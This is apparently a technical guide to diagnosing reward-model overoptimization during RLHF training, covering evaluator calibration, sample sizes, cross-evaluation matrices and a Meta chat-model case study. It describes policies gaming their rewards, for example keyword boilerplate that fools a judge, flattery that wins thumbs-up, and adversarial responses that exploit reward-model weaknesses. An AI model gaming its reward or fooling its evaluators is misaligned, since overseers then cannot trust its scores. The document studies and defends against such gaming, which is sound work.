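A reward of this kind is well calibrated if about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, the team sorted responses into ten bins by score, took the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. The resulting error was 0.074 for the reward and 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same language model.

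The simplest curve to watch is the average reward minus the share of correct answers. It stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for the whole run, so the reward was slightly too low and the policy wasn't learning to inflate it. Accuracy on the 500 evaluation problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% with random rewards.

Another run used only problems that the initial policy usually failed. The average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward model accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, which suggests that the policy hadn't learned to exploit it. The gap more likely arose because the calibration data contained too few hard problems. This kind of mismatch is the usual explanation when a gap is present from the start, whereas a growing gap is a reason to suspect exploitation.

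A reward that gave every response the average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but give the policy no training signal, so the team also checked ranking. A randomly chosen correct answer scored above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. The evidence comes from one training seed per reward, a short run, and a reward model about 15 times the size of the policy. A longer run or a stronger policy might expose errors that did not appear here.

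Teams without answer keys for most of their prompts can mix in some problems that have them. They can also test an ordinary reward model's predictions against people's actual choices. When its scores imply that people would prefer the new response 70% of the time, people should prefer it in about 70% of blind comparisons.

### Tracking several evaluators while training on one

Saini and colleagues' image study, from October 2026, shows what can happen to other evaluators' scores when a policy trains on one evaluator. In one run, the only reward was an aesthetic score, which rates how attractive a picture is without using the prompt. The other evaluators were PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3, which predict human preference, and CLIPScore, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

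| Evaluator | Before training | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 5.16 | 8.84 | 9.35 | 9.66 |
| PickScore | 20.62 | 19.90 | 18.91 | 18.43 |
| ImageReward | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.27 | −1.56 |
| CLIPScore | 0.239 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| HPSv3 | −6.58 | −5.90 | −6.28 | −6.71 |

As the aesthetic score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, three of the other evaluators collapsed. HPSv3 improved at first and ended only slightly below its starting value, although it too is described as collapsing in the paper. A team with HPSv3 as its only held-out evaluator would have seen progress after 50 updates, when CLIPScore had already lost about a third of its value. It is therefore worth including an evaluator that measures something the reward leaves out, which here was the prompt.

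Agreement among evaluators is less informative if they share a bias. Many pictures from the PickScore-trained model had more saturated colours, which Saini and colleagues attribute to a preference in the reward. If the other evaluators also give saturated colours higher scores, all the curves can rise together.

The study flags a decline when an evaluator that isn't the reward falls below its best earlier value by more than the margin of error (half the width of its 95% interval). The team fixed this rule before looking at the numbers. In three of four runs with other rewards, the rule flagged a decline before the last update, although all four runs ended above the untrained model on every evaluator. A flag therefore means that an earlier checkpoint may be better, but it doesn't show that training has done net harm.

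The rule will sometimes raise false alarms, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Before acting on a flag, the team should compare the two checkpoints again on fresh prompts.

### How many comparisons to collect

A win rate from N independent comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√N when it is near 50%. To tell 52% from 50% at two standard errors, the team needs

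2 × 0.5/√N = 0.02, so √N = 50 and N = 2,500

This is the smallest sample in which an observed win rate of 52% would count as a difference. If the true win rate is 52%, the observed rate will be below 52% about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about twice as many comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons that put it two standard errors above 50% | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detection |
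|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 200 |
| 55% | 400 | 800 |
| 52% | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 51% | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Several responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so new prompts reduce the standard error more than extra responses to old ones. Kohli's formula for effective votes applies here too. If a team compares five responses to each of 500 prompts, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,500 comparisons are equivalent to 2,500 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 1,140 independent ones. The standard error is then about 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.

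A noisy judge also shrinks the difference the team is trying to detect. Suppose people prefer the new policy 52% of the time and the judge reverses their choice at random in a quarter of cases. The new policy's win rate under the judge will be 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 51%, which takes four times as many comparisons to distinguish from 50%. If the judge's errors favour one policy, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

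Checking more checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Requiring a change of three standard errors instead of two lowers that chance to about 5%. Li found that a common monitoring method, which repeats a test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives, gave false alarms in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed.

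### How a held-out evaluator wears out

Each time a team uses an evaluator to choose a checkpoint, it optimises slightly against that evaluator. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of one point. The highest measurement will be about 1.9 points above the true win rate on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this inflation. Saini and colleagues similarly made their design decisions on the first 64 prompts of a benchmark, then repeated the main comparison on the other 136.

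Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the evaluator's biases. If the evaluator scores confident answers too highly, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours confidence, and the same bias will affect scores on the new prompts. The final comparison therefore needs an evaluator that wasn't used to choose checkpoints, hyperparameters or training data.

Evaluation data can also leak into training. Someone may add old test comparisons to the next reward model's dataset, or use the held-out judge to filter responses for supervised training. Engineers can leak information without copying any data if they read the evaluator's feedback and write training examples to address it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automated prompt optimiser found that a judge weighted certain keywords heavily. It then wrapped every answer in boilerplate full of them, which raised the score without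 adding substance.

An evaluator can become less accurate even if nobody misuses it, because the policy may move beyond the range where the evaluator is reliable. To check this, the team can have people label a few hundred new comparisons from the latest checkpoint and measure the evaluator's accuracy on them. With 400 pairs and accuracy around 75%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a fall between two such samples has to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. Accuracy may also fall because the new pairs are harder to judge. Comparing how often people agree with one another on the old and new pairs helps show whether they are.

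A judge behind a commercial interface can change without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge repeatedly score an anchor set with human labels during the run. This method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 test runs. Using a judge with downloaded weights avoids the problem.

### Replacing an evaluator

The team should replace an evaluator when its data have leaked, when its accuracy on new human labels has clearly fallen, or when it can no longer separate good checkpoints from better ones. During an overlap period, the old and new evaluators should both score the same saved responses from the initial policy, the latest checkpoint and several checkpoints in between. The team should plot the two sets of scores as separate curves, as it would after replacing a reward model.

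Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why a simple correction often isn't enough. They scored research proposals with old and new versions of three open-weight judges. Depending on the judge, 37% to 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% were different under the new version. Some of this was noise, since scoring twice with the same version also changed the selection, but switching versions added 12 to 35 percentage points.

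They recommend about 200 trial calls on labelled anchors of varied quality, followed by three checks in this order:

1. See whether the new judge still distinguishes good from bad. One new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and no correction can recover the lost information. A judge like that should not go into use.
2. See whether the two versions rank items differently by more than each version differs from itself on a second pass. If so, the new judge has to score the old items again.
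3. If only the average has shifted, adjust the scores using the anchors.

The thresholds for these checks are provisional because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing much of the data. The trial can also underestimate a change. In one test with a pair of commercial judges, the average shifted by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on a larger set.

Anchors of varied quality matter especially in a training run, where responses may improve from weak to strong. One new judge scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than its predecessor did and strong ones 0.43 higher. Suppose a team switches between two such judges partway through a run and corrects the new scores using only weak, early responses as anchors. The correction will add 0.80 to the scores of strong, late responses, which are already 0.43 too high. The late checkpoints will then look 1.23 standard deviations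 better than they would have under the old judge.

If the evaluators disagree about which of two checkpoints is better, people should compare those checkpoints blind. Once the new evaluator has replaced the old one, the old one's comparisons can go into the training data.

### A minimum set and a fuller set

A small laboratory can manage with:

- about 1,000 frozen prompts, plus a few hundred in reserve for the final comparison
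- saved responses from every checkpoint, along with the policy checkpoints and reward model versions themselves
- one frozen judge or reward model with downloaded weights, from a different family than the policy and the proxy
- a few hundred problems with an answer key, if the task allows it
- 400 blind human comparisons between the initial policy and the chosen checkpoint

With 1,000 prompts, the judge's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The human comparisons take 20 hours at three minutes each, and can distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. They also show how often the judge and the proxy make the same mistakes.

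A large laboratory should add:

- a reward model trained on labels that never enter the proxy's data, with new labels set aside for it each round
- two or more judges, chosen for low shared error on the policy's recent responses
- problems with answer keys mixed into training prompts, with the results logged at zero weight
- several hundred new human comparisons each round, with three to five labels per pair
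- about 5,000 blind human comparisons for a release candidate
- a final set of prompts and an evaluator that the training team can't query, run by a separate group
- tests with real users, if the model is part of a product

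## Diagnosing overoptimization during a run

The reward and KL curves don't reveal overoptimization, so a team has to look for it with evaluators outside the training loop. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), teams often skip that evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

A better time is the end of every round, or every few hundred steps if the run has no rounds. The procedure has five steps:

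1. Re-score saved checkpoints. The team takes saved responses from the last checkpoint of each round and from several checkpoints in the current round, and scores them with every saved reward model and every held-out evaluator.
2. Fill in the cross-evaluation matrix. Each row is a policy checkpoint and each column an evaluator. Each cell gives the share of prompts on which that evaluator scores the policy's response above a frozen baseline response.
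3. Compare the reward models used in training with the held-out evaluators, and look for a stretch of training where the first group's scores rise and the second group's fall.
4. Have people compare the checkpoints blind, on prompts where the evaluators disagree and on some where they agree.
5. Decide whether to continue, stop early, roll back, reset the policy or collect labels.

Win rates suit the matrix because they stay the same when only the reward model's offset or scale changes. If the baseline responses come from the initial policy, a 50% win rate means no improvement since the start of training. Teams whose reward comes from a discriminator should also run the fresh-discriminator test described earlier.

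### A worked matrix

Suppose a team has finished three rounds, training π1 against r1, π2 against r2 and π3 against r3. The cells are win rates in percent.

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | **62** | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| π2 | 70 | **63** | 58 | 60 |
| π3 | 74 | 69 | **66** | 55 |

The training log contains only the figures in bold, which rise from 62% to 63% to 66%. The held-out win rate rises from 57% to 60% and then falls to 55%.

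Scores rise from top to bottom in every column, so all three reward models give π3 the highest score, including r1 and r2, which didn't supply the reward in round three. Their agreement is weak evidence, though, because successive reward models usually share a base model and much of their training data.

An earlier hint in the rows is that r2 scores π1 at 57%, five points lower than r1 did, and r3 scores π2 at 58%, five points lower than r2 did. A change of scale can't cause this, so each new reward model must have reversed some of the previous policy's wins. The most likely reason is that it had trained on labelled responses from that policy and learned which ones the old reward model overrated. The logged gain of 3 points in round three is therefore a gain of 8 points under r3 (from 58% to 66%) minus the 5-point drop in π2's score when r3 replaced r2.

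This evidence comes one round late, because the team can't measure how much r3 overrates π3 until it has trained r4 with labels on π3's responses. A five-point drop under the next reward model also doesn't mean that a round has failed. π1 and π2 both dropped five points, yet the held-out win rate rose from π1 to π2. If π3 also dropped five points under r4, it would still score 61%. The gap between the logged and held-out win rates gives an earlier warning. It was 5 points in the first round, 3 in the second and 11 in the third.

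With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two independent held-out win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the drop from 60% to 55% is about 2.3 standard errors. Using the same prompts and baselines for both policies usually makes the comparison more precise. The matrix supports the claim that π3 is worse than π2, but the two-point difference between π1 and π3 is too small to show that π3 is worse than π1.

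### Labelling the disagreements

The held-out evaluator might be wrong about π3, and only new labels can show whether it is. Suppose the team compares π3's responses directly with π2's on the 1,000 prompts, groups the prompts by which response each evaluator scores higher, and has people judge 100 prompts from each group, or all 80 in the smallest.

| Evaluators' choices | Prompts | People prefer π3 |
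|---|---|---|
| r3 and held-out both favour π3 | 380 | 70% |
| Only r3 favours π3 | 290 | 30% |
| Only held-out favours π3 | 80 | 50% |
| Both favour π2 | 250 | 20% |

Where only r3 favours π3, people side with the held-out evaluator 70% of the time. But that group isn't typical, so the team has to weight each group by its size:

0.38 × 70% + 0.29 × 30% + 0.08 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% ≈ 44%

The standard error is about 2.5 points, so people probably do prefer π2. It is also useful to label some prompts where the evaluators agree, because comparing the evaluators can't reveal errors they share. In the first row, both evaluators favour π3, but people prefer π2 on 30% of the prompts.

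The team should now compare checkpoints within round three. Suppose the held-out win rate was 60% at the start, 61% a quarter of the way through, 60% at the halfway point, 57% at three quarters and 55% at the end. The first three figures are indistinguishable, so the team can roll back to any of those checkpoints. The new labels, which pair late responses with earlier ones, can then go into r4's training data, and the next evaluation will need fresh labels.

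### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

In March 2026, Nie and colleagues published a production case in which the two kinds of evidence disagreed. They tested each new version of Meta's chat model for a week on randomly chosen users, typically giving the new and old versions 10% of traffic each. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people used the product during the week, and depth measures how much they used it if they used it at all. The table shows all eight post-launch versions, with reward model win rates against the preceding version and percentage changes in engagement.

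| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

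Version 12, which Nie and colleagues judged to be overfitted, had the highest user-traffic win rate but was the only version to lose depth. A second reward model, which compares two responses directly and did not supply the reinforcement learning reward, also gave it a 66.8% win rate on user traffic. Both models learned from the same kind of preference data, so this looks like another case of shared error.

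The loss in depth is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −5.6% to −0.2% and only just excludes zero. Even if none of the eight versions had changed depth, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one decline this clear. Version 12 was also tested against a strong baseline, version 11, which had just raised depth by 18.2%. The test does show that version 12 brought no measurable gain, despite having the highest win rate.

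The evidence for the 65% ceiling that the team adopted after this failure is poor. Enforcing it would have ruled out version 12, which failed, but also versions 11 and 14, which had the largest gains in breadth. Among the seven versions other than 12, a higher user-traffic win rate almost always went with a larger gain in breadth (rank correlation 0.93). The report says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%.

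The gap between the two win rates is a better sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. This rule also comes from a single failure and was chosen after the fact, so it needs testing on other runs. It isn't entirely clear what the gap measures, because Nie and colleagues describe the two figures both as the same kind of win rate on two sets of prompts and as the results of two reward models trained on different traffic. The first description would suggest that the policy improved only on some kinds of conversation, and the second that it exploited one reward model.

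An out-of-date reward model is another possible cause. The earlier table of reward model versions and data batches covered comparisons of single responses in existing conversations. Reward model accuracy on new data was even lower for live chats, where the labeller talks to the model.

| Trained on data through | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
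| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Near-chance accuracy on the next batch can't by itself explain why version 12 failed, because it was normal in this project. Version 12 came out in late November, and the November reward model was 54.6% accurate on the December batch. The September and October models did even worse on the batches that followed them, yet version 11 came out in late October with excellent results.

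Engagement is also an imperfect measure, partly because some of the gains came from new features. Image generation on request, introduced with version 9, raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test, about as much as the whole version did. People may also use a product more because it flatters them. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to reward flattery. Because of this bias and version 12's failure, they kept such models out of the reinforcement learning reward. Engagement can serve as the gold reward here because Meta wanted to raise it, but it doesn't measure whether the conversations were good for users.

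The published win rates score each version only with its corresponding reward model, and against a different baseline each time. Scoring versions 11 and 12 with the October, November and December reward models, against one fixed set of responses, would have shown whether version 12's gains disappeared under later reward models.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Held-out evaluations take time and money, so teams also look for warning signs they can compute at every step, such as disagreement among several reward models. A variance penalty tested by Coste and colleagues reduced overoptimization, which is indirect evidence that disagreement can serve as a warning sign.

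In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same gold-labelled comparisons with different random seeds, then measured how the models' disagreement correlated with gold reward. The correlation was practically zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses from the initial policy, but −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to make the two models disagree. Very high disagreement is therefore a bad sign, but small changes at a low level are a poor guide to quality.

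Low disagreement within an ensemble of reward models does not rule out overoptimization, because all the members may make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in their dialogue data contained lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses contained them. In a summarisation task, the ensemble-trained policy's summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original text. The researchers suggest that ensemble disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimates it far from the data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

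*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this. If the members' errors average out to zero, the gold reward of a policy trained on n members approaches the best achievable value, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the optimum for the biased average, and adding members doesn't fix this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned grade-school mathematics from the judgments of several language models. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept climbing, much as happened with a single judge.

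False alarms are also common. Reward models with different zero points can appear to disagree, so the team should centre each model's scores within a prompt before comparing them. The models can also disagree about unfamiliar responses, even when those responses are better than the old ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement normally falls during reinforcement learning, particularly when the KL penalty is weak.

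Comparing the reward model with a judge that wasn't trained on the preference data gives a stronger warning of overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they evaluated their policies with a prompted language model, PaLM 2, than when they used their larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

### Attacking the reward model first

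A team can also look for a reward model's errors before the main run. Bukharin and colleagues do this by training an adversarial policy that earns reward for responses that the target reward model scores above the initial policy's average for the prompt but a second reward model scores very low.

The attack exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and one to responses without punctuation. In 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs, depending on the reward model, people judged the response with the higher score to be worse.

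Language-model judges sometimes missed the problem. Against one reward model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while the Llama 405B judge confirmed only 24%. The judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same whichever response came first, which lowers its figure, but a gap that wide suggests the adversarial responses also fooled the judge. A held-out judge could be fooled in the same way during training.

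The team then added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each matching a preferred ordinary response with a rejected adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the improved reward model stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps. In the experiment with a gold model, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, barely reflected the improvement, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%.

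The main policy may not find the same weakness as a successful attack. When the researchers trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal length, its responses counted as successful attacks on only about 8% of prompts. Many were good responses with small quirks such as too much formatting. The attack is most useful as a source of patterns to search for in the policy's responses. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the method can only find errors that a second reward model doesn't share.

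### Length, style, entropy and sudden spikes

Length and style are easy to track but only loosely related to gold reward. A length check would not have flagged version 12 of Meta's model, whose responses averaged 50.2 tokens, compared with 50.8 for version 11. The share of responses with lists rose from 7.6% to 9.9% between those versions, but it reached 13.2% in the successful version 14. Nie and colleagues mention a spike in emoji use around version 12, yet their results table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's responses and 20.2% of version 10's.

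Style can also drift for reasons unrelated to the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating earlier turns of the conversation.

Two checks help to tell whether a drift in some feature of the responses, such as more frequent lists, is harmless or exploits the reward model. The first is to compare how common the feature is among preferred and rejected responses in the training data, as Nie and colleagues routinely do. If lists appear in 8% of both, the data don't justify the policy using them half the time. The second is to rewrite a sample of responses without the feature and score them again. If the policy's lead over the baseline disappears when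 its lists are rewritten as prose, the lead came from the format, and people can then judge whether the lists helped readers.

Wolf and colleagues blamed falling entropy for the failure of policies that continued from an overoptimized checkpoint, but there is limited evidence linking entropy to gold reward over a run. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observed that late in training, responses to the same prompt became more similar and the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. Such close scores can harm training with GRPO. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, so differences that may be noise lead to full-sized updates.

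Entropy also falls when a policy learns to give the one correct answer to a problem, which can be mistaken for overoptimization. Logging entropy separately for open-ended prompts and for prompts with a single answer removes many of these false alarms. The spread of reward model scores across responses to the same prompt is worth plotting beside entropy.

There is clearer, though limited, evidence that sudden reward spikes indicate overoptimization. In the Cooper experiment with a fixed reward model, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 just as accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed. New reward models, new prompts and, for total reward, a new KL reference can also cause spikes. Re-scoring responses saved before and after the spike, with one reward model and on the same prompts, rules out these causes. A smooth curve doesn't rule out overoptimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*,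 using several judges made the reward curve noticeably smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

### Patterns in hidden states

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Huang and colleagues compared the policy's hidden states for eight responses that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups, where 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction.

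The groups differ, but the researchers had sorted the responses before comparing them. They did not test whether hidden states could pick out new cases or track gold reward during a run. The groups might also differ in something superficial. In one case the paper describes, the reward model had learned to reward apologies, and apologies would have similar hidden states whether or not a reward model overrated them.

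Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same response changed significantly as the policy trained, so a threshold set for this measure on one checkpoint may be wrong for the next. Running all saved responses through a frozen copy of the initial policy would give a stable scale.

Their main proposal is to feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and update a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%, which is good evidence for the training method but doesn't show that hidden states can warn of overoptimization. The paper also treats the method's higher reward curve as a sign of more effective training, although the curves it compares come from different reward models.

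Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take their measurements inside the reward model instead. They train it to keep only the information that predicts preferences, and then calculate how far each response lies from the initial policy's responses in that compressed space:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the initial policy's responses. Dividing by the covariance makes a given distance count for more in directions where those responses vary little. If the representations follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, and the method flags a response when fewer than 1% of the initial policy's responses would be as far from the mean. The researchers propose using the share of flagged responses as a warning sign for early stopping.

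Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were far from the initial policy's responses, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close. GPT-4 labeled the exploiting responses, so the result depends on its judgment rather than a gold reward. Out of 1,000 responses, about 10 would be flagged by chance, or more if the representations aren't normally distributed. Testing a second batch of initial-policy responses gives the real false-alarm rate. A response may also be distant because it is better than anything the initial policy wrote. If the team retrains the reward model, they have to recompute the mean μ and covariance Σ with the new version on the same stored responses. Otherwise, the share of flagged responses can jump even if the policy hasn't changed.

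### Choosing a response

None of these warning signs tracks gold reward closely enough to justify ending a run by itself, but they are reasons to fill in the matrix early. Some causes look the same even in the matrix until people have labelled new responses. For example, an out-of-date held-out evaluator can produce the same falling column as overoptimization.

A failed reward model can resemble an exploited one, because both misjudge the current policy's responses. Testing the reward model on old comparisons with reliable human labels helps to tell them apart. An exploited model should still rank those responses about as well as earlier versions did, while a model that has failed, perhaps because of bad labels or a faulty update, ranks them worse.

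Stopping early is enough when the held-out win rate has only levelled off. Once it has clearly fallen, the team should roll back to a checkpoint from before the decline. If the earlier checkpoints have also lost most of their variety, resetting to the initial policy is safer, because in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies that continued from overoptimized checkpoints never recovered. In either case, further training needs a reward model trained on both the old and new labels.

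| Diagnosis | Typical pattern | Distinguishing test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Proxy and held-out win rates both rise | People prefer the newer checkpoint in blind comparisons | Continue |
| Overoptimization | Proxy win rate rises while held-out win rate stalls or falls | People don't prefer the newer checkpoint; the reward model still ranks old labelled pairs well | Stop early if quality has stalled; roll back if it has fallen; reset the policy if variety is gone; collect labels on late responses |
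| Reward model rescaling | Raw reward jumps when the reward model changes | Win rates and rankings on the same saved responses stay the same | Continue, with re-anchored scores; check the weight of any KL or length penalty |
| Stale evaluator | Held-out win rate stalls or falls while proxy win rate rises | People prefer the newer checkpoint; the evaluator's accuracy on new labels has dropped | Continue; collect labels and replace the evaluator, with an overlap period |
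| Reward model failure | Rankings of old responses change sharply after an update | The new reward model is less accurate than the old one on pairs where people agree | Stop; roll back the policy and the reward model to before the update; collect or correct labels, then retrain |
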